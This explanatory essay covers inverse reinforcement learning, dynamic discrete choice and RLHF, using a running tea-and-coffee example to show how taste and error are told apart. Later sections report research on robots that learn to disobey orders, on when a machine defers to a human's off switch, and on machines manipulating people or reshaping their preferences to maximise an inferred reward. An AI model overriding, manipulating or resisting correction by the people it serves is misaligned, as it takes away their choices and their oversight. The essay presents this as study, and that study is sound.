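The economist John Rust built a model of this kind in 1987 to explain when a bus company replaces its engines. In his approach, known as *dynamic discrete choice*, each option has a shock that the chooser sees and the analyst doesn't. It extends Ruth's model over time, with the log-sum as the value of a future state.

In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formulas in a different way. Many policies would match the averages in a record. Their *maximum-entropy* method picks the one with the most random choices, so that it assumes nothing the record doesn't support. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the two fields as having "almost identical probabilistic structure but completely different vocabularies". *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) compares their equations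 and finds that the same reward and discount factor lead to the same Q and the same choice probabilities.

There is less agreement about what the maximum-entropy method implies about the person. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that one can treat entropy either as the analyst's rule for choosing among policies or as a bonus the person enjoys. Under the second interpretation, the person is like Nadia, who likes mixing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the same method as assuming a particular suboptimal way of planning, which makes the person like Colin.

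These descriptions lead to opposite advice from the same estimate. An economist who fits 0.847 to the drinks record and reads the randomness as taste will report that removing coffee lowers welfare by 0.357 a morning. An engineer who fits 0.847 and trains a machine to maximise the fitted reward will get one that serves tea every day. Both fitted the record correctly. Their welfare judgements differ because the economist then counts the random term as part of welfare and the engineer leaves it out.

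Records of choices that affect later choices can tell some of these people apart. Suppose someone picks a floor to work on. One floor has a machine with only tea, and the other has tea and coffee. If this choice also follows the logit rule with β at 1, and we ignore discounting, the predictions are these:

| Why later choices vary | Value of the floor with both drinks | Probability of choosing it |
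|---|---|---|
| Taste shocks | 1.204 | 59% |
| Bonus for mixing | 1.204 | 59% |
| Errors the person doesn't foresee | 0.847 | 50% |
| Errors the person foresees | 0.593 | 44% |

The tea-only floor is worth 0.847 in every row. The third row corresponds to *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. According to Rawat and Rust, it uses the logit rule for each action but values future states as if the person would always choose the best action there, so it treats variation as "optimization error". Its likelihood applies the menu test again, and depends in the same way on what the person foresees.

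Some early methods used a different kind of randomness. In *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024), simulated agents move around a grid. They take their best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise pick any action at random, as if blown off course. O'Briant finds that these "wind shocks" leave the reward only partly identified, and that replacing them with taste shocks solves the problem.

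The drinks record suggests why. If Colin pressed a random button on 60 mornings and the right one on the other 40, he would get 40 + 30 = 70 teas, whether tea was slightly better for him or vastly better. If his choices varied because of taste shocks instead, an analyst could infer how much better tea was for him, because a larger difference would produce fewer coffees. This gives the analyst a good reason to hope that people have taste shocks, but it isn't evidence that they do.

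### Weak preference or unstable taste

The record of someone's choices determines only the product of β and the gap in reward, so programmers usually hold β constant. The fitted gap is then smaller the more that person's choices vary.

This goes wrong for people whose wants are strong but changeable. Suppose that when two drinks machines offer the same drinks, Ruth uses the nearer one on 75% of mornings, which saves her a minute's walk. With β at 1, the saved minute is worth ln 3, or 1.10, while tea is worth only 0.847 more than coffee. A system that compared the two figures would send her to a nearby machine with only coffee rather than make her walk an extra minute for tea. But on a tea morning she might gladly walk ten. The figure of 0.847 is low because her coffee mornings offset her tea mornings, so it is a poor measure of how much either drink matters to her on the day.

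We can at least express these values in money. If a 20-cent discount on coffee makes the two drinks sell equally well, then 0.847 is worth 20 cents. Losing the coffee then costs Ruth about 8 cents a morning if the variation is taste, and benefits Colin by about 6 cents if it is error. An office could use these figures to decide whether the question is worth its time. But, like the one-cent bonus on tea, the discount can't show whether the variation is taste or error.

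### Splitting behaviour into reward and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much can be learned about a person's reward without assuming any particular link between reward and behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and slips. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't help.

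Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward R we can choose a planner that ignores R and outputs the policy π. The drinks record is therefore consistent with the person loving hot chocolate, if their planner ignores what they want.

This matters for anyone who acts on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. Under the theorem, any policy the helper follows has, for some reward function, at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If tea were worth −1 and coffee 1, serving tea every day would have a regret of 2 a day. Serving each drink half the time would have a regret of 1 a day, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

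Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that outputs π regardless
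- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- the same reward with its sign reversed, and a planner that takes the lowest

Every sensible pair also has an opposite. If a person wants R and plans with p, then someone who wants −R and plans with a reversed planner behaves identically, and the second description is only slightly longer than the first. In the logit rule, for example, reversing the sign of every value and setting β to −1 changes no probabilities. The 70/30 record is then consistent with someone who prefers coffee but tends to choose the drink they like less.

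A record of someone's behaviour and a preference for short descriptions can't rule out absurd accounts of that person, even ones nobody would believe of a colleague. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to state, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim about length as a conjecture with informal support, and concede that a program's length depends on the programming language and that one could contrive a language in which the right account was the shortest.

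They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be learned from observation alone. The result also applies to the evidence for telling Ruth from Colin. Colin's groan when the coffee starts to pour and his offer to pay for the button's removal are both behaviour, and a planner that ignores his reward can output both. They count as evidence that he wanted tea only if we assume that people tend to groan at what they don't want and pay for what they do want.

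Those assumptions are modest, and almost everyone makes them about other people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in their judgements of each other's irrationality, and infer that people must share some normative assumptions. The theorem rules out learning what people want from behaviour alone, but leaves open how much a machine could learn from behaviour combined with a few commonplace assumptions about groaning.

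### Is a change of taste just noise?

Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise may not avoid these difficulties, because bias is much harder to handle than noise. Suppose a shopper values a keyboard at $25, with random noise that has a standard deviation of $5. If the shopper first thinks of a two-digit number, the valuation moves a quarter of the way towards it, to $38.75 for 80 or $23.75 for 20.

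Noise around a fixed $25 can explain a few such answers, but with enough of them it is no longer believable that the errors keep following the number. The remaining explanations are that the keyboard is worth $25 to a shopper who is biased by numbers, or that it is really worth more to the shopper after they have thought of a high number. Both explanations fit the answers equally well and are about equally complicated. A preference for simple planners would favour the second, which is wrong here, and a preference for simple rewards would give wrong answers for people with complicated tastes in food or music.

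Changing tastes can fall on either side of this line. If Ruth's moods are independent draws that nothing else predicts, they behave statistically like noise, so the fit recovers v and more data makes the estimate more precise. But even a machine that has learned v perfectly leaves her 0.357 worse off each morning if it serves tea every day.

If her moods follow something, such as her sleep, the variation has a structure and we face the keyboard problem. Either coffee is worth more to her after a bad night, or tiredness biases her towards it. Most people would accept the first explanation for coffee and the second for an online purchase at three in the morning. The data could look the same in both cases, so these different judgements must come from what we already believe about tiredness, coffee and shopping.

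### Modelling the mistakes

Another approach is to build specific mistakes into the planner. In work from 2015 and 2016 that Armstrong and Mindermann summarise, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with their planning biases, including *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. They showed that a model that treats every mistake as random noise can fail when people repeat the same mistake, because the repetition counts as evidence that they like the result.

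In such a model of Oscar's smoking, a reward or regret t hours away might count for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. On a bad day, the cigarette is worth 5 to him at once and brings regret of 8 an hour later. At breakfast, an hour before his friend offers him one, he compares 5/2 = 2.5 with 8/3 = 2.67 and resolves not to smoke. When his friend holds out the packet, he compares 5 with 8/2 = 4 and smokes. On a day with a weaker craving, when the cigarette is worth only 3, he refuses the offer. The same two values explain both his resolution and his lapse on the bad day, whereas if we modelled him as a noisy planner, we would have to treat the combination as a coincidence.

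In this model, the cigarette is a mistake because 8 is more than 5 when neither is discounted. That view is reasonable, but it depends on the modeller's choice to assign the discount to the planner. If the modeller instead put the discount in Oscar's reward, because he really does care more about the present hour, the same numbers would describe a man who gets what he wants at the time. Modelling bias explicitly is better than hiding this normative assumption in a noise term, because readers can easily see the assumption and argue with it.

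The wrong model of mistakes can also distort the inferred reward. If Colin slips at a constant rate, he will choose tea over coffee on 70% of mornings and tea over cold water with milk just as often. Under the logit rule, we would infer that coffee and cold water with milk are equally good. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since analysed mathematically how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

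Later researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, starting from a noisily rational one, or to account for the effort that attention takes. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who aren't fully rational, or on telling whether such people can't optimise or have false beliefs. They observe that humans can't be perfect optimisers if a computer beats every human at chess.

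Progress is easiest when we know the reward in advance. Rust and colleagues studied professional tennis players' serves, assuming that a server wants to win the game. This let them attribute poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs about what would work. We can make a similar assumption about chess players, but we don't know in advance what someone choosing a drink wants.

### Raters who change their minds

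These ideas are most widely used to train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A *reward model* learns to score each response, and the logit rule, usually with β at 1, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When a rater changes their mind about a pair, the two learned scores move closer together, just as choosing coffee on some mornings moves its estimated value closer to tea's.

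Few studies have the same rater answer the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

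Two randomly chosen mornings from the 70/30 drinks record would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the "slightly better" judgements were about as stable as Ruth's or Colin's choice of drink. But the sample is very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the overall figure would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and the difference between the two kinds of judgement could be chance.

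An agreement rate of 68% also has more than one explanation. Every rater might choose one option 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time on every pair, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or raters might have firm views on 36% of pairs and answer at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. Every answer carries some information about what the rater wants in the first case, but most answers carry none in the second.

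Because the "slightly better" judgements were so unstable, the researchers left them out and fitted their model to 291 clear preferences. This makes sense if the aim is to find a strong signal. But a mild preference that changes with the occasion then has no influence on the reward, whether or not satisfying it would have been good for the user.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and question whether many ratings express a preference at all. They searched two existing datasets for pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of pairs in the first dataset and 35.7% in the second. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging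 a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

They then classified 44 conflicts over identical material. They judged 57% to be *non-attitudes*, where the rater has no real preference and answers because the task demands it. Another 32% were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Most of the rest looked like misreadings, and only one conflict looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

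These percentages don't show how often raters contradict themselves, because all 44 cases came from a set of conflicts. They also depend on a judgement about content, since Ghafouri and colleagues call a conflict a non-attitude when the material offers no plausible basis for a preference. It is therefore unsurprising that every conflict over a bland greeting fell into that class.

Their finding about harm ratings is stronger. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding raters doesn't average out this inconsistency, so it behaves like bias. We can't tell from these figures which half was right about the harm.

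Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the random utility reading. If someone prefers response A in 75% of contexts, they think it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference. They object to doing the same when people have no preference, or when the variation depends on wording or the order of the options. Still, they count stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, and Ruth's wish for coffee would fail that test on most mornings.

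Whether variation in a rating is an error depends on what is being rated. A rater's mood should not change their judgement of how dangerous a text is, just as it should not change their estimate of a weight. Choosing which reply they would rather receive is more like choosing a drink, and they may want a brisk answer on Monday and a patient one on Thursday and be right both times. A consistency test that suits ratings of danger will discard good information about these preferences.

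### Trusting some answers less

Instead of discarding doubtful answers, one can make them count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

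where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, an answer with D at 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and an answer with D at 0.8 gets 0.05. When β is near zero, the model expects a near-even split whatever the rewards are, so it learns almost nothing from that answer.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases. One describes an outspoken woman called Linda who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more probable than the first. The researchers simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They report that language models trained with the variable β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without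 it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The method counts any departure from an assumed underlying preference as error. This is fine for the Linda problem, because logic settles the answer. For drinks, the result depends on what the judging model labels as bias. Suppose someone usually has tea, and the model therefore assigns each of the 30 coffees a D of 0.8 and each tea 0.2. The fitted gap between tea and coffee rises from 0.847 to about 4.6, which implies that the person wants tea on 99 mornings in 100. That would correct Colin's record but erase most of what Ruth's contains. Evidence from questions with right answers can't show how often a judging model would confuse records like Ruth's with records like Colin's.

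### Letting raters decline to choose

Some reversals may occur because raters have to pick between two responses they can't compare. Such a rater may choose at random and choose differently next time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that this rater will look irrational to a machine designed on the assumption that everyone can rank all options, although the rater has made no mistake. They recommend letting the machine represent *incomplete preferences*, in which some options are not ranked against each other.

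A model that gives each option a single score fits such people badly. One example is the person who can't compare coffee with either fresh or stale tea and picks at random, but who takes fresh tea over stale 99 times in 100. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores put coffee halfway between the two teas. The model then predicts a preference for fresh tea over coffee that the person doesn't have (68% rather than 50%) and understates the preference for fresh tea over stale (81% rather than 99%).

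Letting people answer "about the same" is only a partial remedy. Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study gave that answer in 148 of the 821 judgements the researchers kept, but it doesn't distinguish people who find two responses equally good from people who can't compare them. A separate "can't say" button would make that distinction and reduce the number of answers people give only because the task demands one. It wouldn't help Ruth, who can say exactly which drink she wants each morning.

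To learn from someone like her, the reward model needs information about the occasion as well as the options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* partly does this by making the score depend on stored facts about the user. Its results give reason for caution about relying on old facts. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the response that used their stored facts in 38.7% of comparisons and the response that ignored them in 41.9%. When the language model was told to use the facts whenever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

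There are several possible reasons for this. Results varied a good deal between language models, so some models may just use personal details clumsily. But in one of the paper's examples, someone who once asked for explanations suited to their profession now wants a general overview. A system that applies the earlier request is using a real preference at the wrong time.

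## Choose whether to impose, restrict or leave the choice open

Someone who has estimated what a person wants can use the estimate to choose for the person, to remove some of the options, or only to make suggestions. Governments face the same decision when they decide whether to require everyone to take one option (a *mandate*) or let people choose for themselves. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023; revised January 2026) compares these policies for a population whose members want different things and sometimes choose badly.

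### When a mandate beats free choice

Let u(i) be what option i is worth to a person. The best mandate imposes the option with the highest average u, which gives people max E[u(i)] on average. If nobody made errors, free choice would give them E[max u(i)]. This can't be lower, because each person's best option is worth at least as much to them as the mandated one, and it is higher if some people strictly prefer another option. In Ruth's craving table, the best mandate gives 0.7 and error-free choice gives 1.

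Errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose people's choices are statistically independent of their wants, so that those who want coffee take it no more often than those who want tea. Free choice then gives Σ p(i)·E[u(i)], where p(i) is the share of people who take option i. This weighted average can't exceed the largest E[u(i)], so the best mandate does at least as well. With the craving table and a 70/30 record, free choice would give only 0.58, the same as the imposed coin.

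Between these extremes, suppose people choose their best option with probability α and otherwise choose without regard to their wants. Free choice now gives

α·E[max u(i)] + (1 − α)·Σ p(i)·E[u(i)].

In the craving example this is α + 0.58(1 − α), which is higher than 0.7 when α is above 0.29. Someone who attends to their wants on only a third of mornings would do better without the mandate. With the extreme-value model, the figures 1, 0.58 and 0.7 become 1.204, 0.593 and 0.847, and α has to be above 0.42 for the person to do better without the mandate.

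Manski and Sheshinski note that α can be either the share of people who always choose well or the share of occasions on which one person avoids a lapse. To apply their results to one person's mornings, we must assume that a satisfied want on Monday is comparable with one on Thursday, just as they assume that utility is comparable between people. They also assume that nobody's choice affects what an option is worth to anyone else. For mornings, this means yesterday's coffee can't change the value of today's, which rules out satiation. They give each person a stable utility function, so Ruth's function has to include her state.

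The expected loss from an error is its probability multiplied by how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists usually measure only the probability, which doesn't show how much people lose. Their example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people's choices between programmes against a deadly disease changed with the wording. All the programmes led to the same expected number of deaths, so someone who cared only about that number would lose nothing by switching between them.

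If we know how large a person's misjudgements can be, we may be able to reject a mandate without knowing how often they occur. Someone who never misjudges the value of an option by more than δ can lose at most 2δ by choosing, since at worst they overrate one option and underrate a better one by δ each. Tea every day leaves Ruth 0.357 worse off than error-free choice, so free choice is certainly better for her if δ is below about 0.178.

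### What the planner can't see

A mandate can depend on anything the planner observes, such as the thermometer reading in the earlier example. Manski and Sheshinski discuss a medical guideline of this sort, which recommends routine checks for a woman whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is below 1.7%, and something more aggressive if it is higher. Her doctor may also know how old her relatives were when they became ill, which the prediction leaves out. A doctor who uses such information well will make better decisions than one who follows the guideline.

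It is doubtful that doctors use it well. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1989 and found that statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians, even when the clinicians had extra information. Manski and Sheshinski reply that these studies compared predictions and left out what patients want. They add that a wrong estimate does harm only if it leads to the wrong treatment. A doctor who estimates a 3% risk at 5% is still on the correct side of the threshold.

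Ruth also has private information, her mood, but her task is easier than the doctor's. She only has to notice what she wants now, and the drink arrives a minute later. The medical evidence is more relevant when she orders on Sunday for the whole week.

### How little the averages reveal

Manski and Sheshinski restate a result that Manski proved in 1997. Suppose a drink either satisfies a person or doesn't, and we know that tea would do so on a share a of mornings and coffee on a share b. A perfect chooser is satisfied whenever at least one of the drinks would do, which is at most a + b of the time. A perverse chooser, who always takes the worse drink, is satisfied only when both would do, which is at least a + b − 1 of the time. All we know about free choice is therefore that its success rate is between

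max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a + b, 1).

If tea would satisfy a person on 90% of mornings and coffee on 80%, letting them choose will satisfy them on at least 70%. But if the figures are 70% and 30%, letting them choose could satisfy them on anywhere from 0% to 100% of mornings, so an adviser could know exactly how well each mandate would work and still know nothing about how well the person chooses.

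The drinks record narrows this range. Suppose exactly one drink would satisfy the person each morning, tea on 70 mornings and coffee on 30, and they also take tea 70 times and coffee 30 times. If they take x of the coffees on tea mornings, they must take x of the teas on coffee mornings, so they are satisfied on 100 − 2x mornings. Since x can't exceed 30, they are satisfied on at least 40. Tea every day would satisfy them on 70, so free choice is better if x is below 15. The office should therefore keep the coffee if the person wanted more than half of the coffees they took, provided all satisfied wants matter equally.

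### Why the best menu doesn't simply grow

Manski and Sheshinski show that the best menu for a planner to offer can change in a less orderly way than by adding options as people choose better. They imagine three people and three shops along a line. A shop's value to a person falls with the square of its distance. People choose between the open shops by the logit rule, and their errors don't count towards their welfare. For any fixed menu, people do better as the rationality parameter rises. Opening one shop is best when the parameter is very low, and opening all three is best when it is high.

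In between, the ranking of the menus changes. With the locations in the example, the best menu is at first the middle shop alone. As mistakes become rarer, it becomes the left and middle shops, then the left and right shops, and finally all three. The middle shop drops out because the people at the ends sometimes go there by mistake, while the person who lives beside it loses little by going to one of the others. It is included again once mistakes are rare.

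The same could happen with one person whose ideal strength of coffee varies. Medium may be the best choice for a machine with one button. If the person can tell weak from strong fairly well, a machine with only weak and strong may be better than one with all three, because the person would sometimes press medium by mistake on days when weak or strong was ideal. This result depends on counting every departure from the highest fixed value as an error. If the departures were taste shocks, removing the medium button could not make the person better off.

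### Weighing taste against error

An adviser who doesn't know whether the variation is taste or error can weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities. Let w be the adviser's probability for taste shocks, and p the share of occasions on which the person takes the usual option. Under the logit model with β at 1, imposing that option has an expected cost of

w·(−ln p)

and an expected gain of

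(1 − w)·(v − Σ p·v),

where v is the value of the usual option and the sum is the average value of what the person now chooses. With two options, v − Σ p·v equals (1 − p)·ln[p/(1 − p)]. For the drinks record, the cost is 0.357w and the gain is 0.254(1 − w). They are equal when w is 0.254/(0.357 + 0.254), or about 0.42.

| Share taking the usual option | Loss if the variation is taste | Gain if it is error | Impose only if w is below |
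|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.162 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 0.254 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.220 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.82 |

The less often someone departs from their usual option, the more confident the adviser must be that the departures are wanted before leaving them alone. If the departures are errors, their rarity implies a large gap in value between the options, so each one loses a lot of value. But when someone chooses the usual option 99% of the time, little is at stake either way.

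These break-even points assume that a unit of utility matters equally under both readings. This can't be confirmed from the record, because the unit is set by the size of the random part, which is a change of taste under one reading and a slip under the other. The break-even point at 70/30 would fall from 0.42 to 0.26 if a unit mattered twice as much when the variation is taste, and rise to 0.59 if it mattered half as much. Money can supply a common unit, since the same person pays in both cases. With the earlier 20-cent discount on coffee, the loss is about 8 cents a morning and the gain about 6, which again gives 0.42.

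The same calculation can include the other two explanations. An adviser who thought the person equally likely to resemble Ruth, Colin, Nadia or Tom would expect tea every day to change welfare by (−0.357 + 0.254 − 0.357 + 0.336)/4, a loss of about 0.03.

Finding out the cause of the variation is often better than acting on a guess. At the break-even point, leaving the choice open and imposing tea have the same expected value. An adviser who learned the cause first would impose tea only if the variation was error, and would gain 0.58 × 0.254 = 0.148 a morning on average. At the same exchange rate, that is about 3.5 cents a morning, or $7 over 200 working days, which is enough to justify a short conversation to find out.

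### Machines that wait for an answer

In artificial intelligence, the same problem appears as the question of when a machine should defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over U. Its incentive to wait is

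Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead.

A rational human lets the robot act exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better if U could be either positive or negative. If the human presses the switch at random, the robot has no reason to wait, because waiting then yields an average of the results of acting and switching off. For the same reason, a mandate was at least as good as choices unrelated to wants.

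The game fits the drinks machine if "going ahead" means serving tea, "switching off" means serving coffee, and U is the advantage of tea that morning. Waiting then means letting the person choose, so Δ is 0.357 for Ruth and −0.254 for Colin, which are the effects of the "always tea" policy with their signs reversed. To serve people well, the machine should therefore wait for Ruth's choice but give Colin tea without waiting for his.

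Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show what happens when the robot is uncertain and the human makes errors. If the robot's distribution over U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction).

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and a correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness are great enough to outweigh the harm from mistaken corrections. A car that drives a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is unreliable.

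If each drink has a fixed reward, the machine's uncertainty, σ², shrinks with every morning it observes. Once σ² is close to 0, the machine stops deferring to anyone who makes errors. With taste shocks, the reward depends on Ruth's mood. More data can reveal how much her mood varies but not what it is today, so σ² does not shrink to 0 and the machine still has a reason to defer. A machine that wrongly assumes fixed rewards will therefore defer to Ruth when it is new and override her once it has plenty of data.

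Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot made more uncertain than its evidence justifies waits more readily but does less good, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### Obeying orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a robot that receives a long series of orders. If the robot uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that estimate, it can do better than one that always obeys, though they admit that a coffee robot that ignores orders would sell badly. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it learns to disobey, and in the long run it follows an order only when that order is best.

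*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) proves that a robot can serve someone like Colin by choosing whatever he has asked for most often so far. For a 70/30 record, the paper's bound implies that the robot will serve fewer than 12 wrong drinks in total on average, however long it runs. With Ruth, the same rule keeps serving the wrong drink on 30 mornings in 100.

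Both proofs depend on the person's wants staying fixed. Milli and colleagues come closest to Ruth's case in simulations where the robot's model omits features that matter to the person. Those robots disobey too much and can do worse than a robot that always obeys, while robots whose model includes irrelevant features err towards obedience and still do well. Ruth's mood is one of these missing features. Milli and colleagues advise giving the robot too many features rather than too few, which would help Ruth if the machine can measure something that tracks her mood.

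They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and calculates how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to follow that order. If the rate is well below 100%, a feature is probably missing. The check works when some orders make no sense under any preferences the robot can represent. It would not detect Ruth's moods, because each order for coffee or tea makes sense for someone who likes that drink. Only the two orders together are hard to explain, and a robot that assumes a fixed reward will treat the variation as noise.

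Chan and colleagues show that serving the most frequent request can go permanently wrong when someone is still learning what they like. If a new colleague's first coffee is bad, they may ask for tea from then on, and the robot will never give them the second coffee that would have changed their mind. The best robots in the paper's simulations let the person try each option, then watch what they ask for before settling on one. The office should therefore not remove any option because of what a newcomer chooses in their first weeks.

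### When helping becomes overriding

Armstrong and Mindermann draw a darker conclusion from the same reasoning. Suppose a machine maximises a reward R that it has attributed to a person, and it models that person as less than fully rational. If it leaves the person alone, they will earn less than the maximum R. Changing their behaviour so that they earn the maximum is certain to increase R, so the machine will do this if it can, whether by manipulative advertising or more drastic means.

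Colin gains 0.254, as before, and he might be glad of a cure for his slips. If the machine gave Ruth the same treatment, it would record the same gain, but she would lose 0.357 because she would stop responding to her moods. The machine's later data would not reveal the mistake, because she would now choose tea every morning, as predicted.

Treating the variation as taste removes this incentive, because Ruth already takes the best drink for each mood and there is nothing to correct. But a different incentive remains if the machine can influence her cravings. If satisfying either craving is worth 1, the machine scores the same whichever she has. It could keep the office cold so that she always wants tea, then serve only tea and get a perfect score. If a satisfied craving for coffee were worth 3, the machine would gain by making her want coffee all the time. Counting her momentary wants as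 part of her good is therefore safe only if the machine can't choose them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger that arises even with a perfectly rational person. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, Ruth's present life scores 0.5 by her present preferences. A machine could give her new preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy. Her life would then score 1 by the new preferences and 0.497 by the old ones. If the machine assigns 1% probability to the new preferences being the ones that count, changing her has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.497 = 0.502, slightly more than the 0.5 for leaving her alone.

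They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward badly. As they acknowledge, this definition leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, so under it, turning an imperfect person into a perfect maximiser is an improvement. Many people would object to such treatment even if the reward were correct. The objection applies whether the variation is taste or error, but not knowing which it is makes the objection more urgent, because the machine may be changing people to maximise the wrong reward.

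### Matching how often people want things

A milder version of the problem arises when a language model answers a request such as "Please suggest a drink", an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the reward model will score the first slightly higher. A language model trained only to maximise the score will then give that response every time. The paper uses the term *preference collapse* for cases where training makes a model practically ignore what a minority prefers.

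Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If the penalty has weight λ, the trained model's odds of saying tea rather than coffee are the original odds multiplied by exp(d/λ), where d is the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee. If d is 0.847, λ is 1 and the original model was equally likely to say either, the trained model says tea 70% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises this to 99.98%. If the original model instead favoured tea by nine to one, the trained model would say tea 95% of the time with λ at 1. The result therefore depends on the penalty and the original model as well as on people's preferences, and Xiao and colleagues point out that this holds even when the reward model is perfect.

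They look for a term R(π), depending only on a response's probability π, that makes the trained model reproduce the frequencies in the reward model. The model maximises Σ π·[r + R(π)], where r is the reward. At the maximum, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires π to be proportional to exp(r), so r is ln π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −ln π + constant.

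The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that don't affect the result. The average of −ln π is entropy, so the model maximises average reward plus entropy, which is Nadia's formula. Matching frequencies is the ideal policy for a person who likes mixing for its own sake.

At first, this version made the smaller of two language models produce unnatural text, probably because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model scores them unreliably. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the matching term only to responses that resemble natural language. By their measure, the two models then came 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's frequencies than with standard training. This result shows that the method works as designed, but not that users were happier with the answers. Xiao and colleagues want matching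 used only for questions with no single correct answer.

Their concern is variation between raters, where matching has a clear appeal. If 70 people always want tea and 30 always want coffee, a model that always suggests tea never pleases the coffee drinkers. A model that matches the split suggests tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time, so it pleases each tea drinker 70% of the time and each coffee drinker 30% of the time. The average number of people satisfied falls from 70 to 58, but the benefits are less one-sided.

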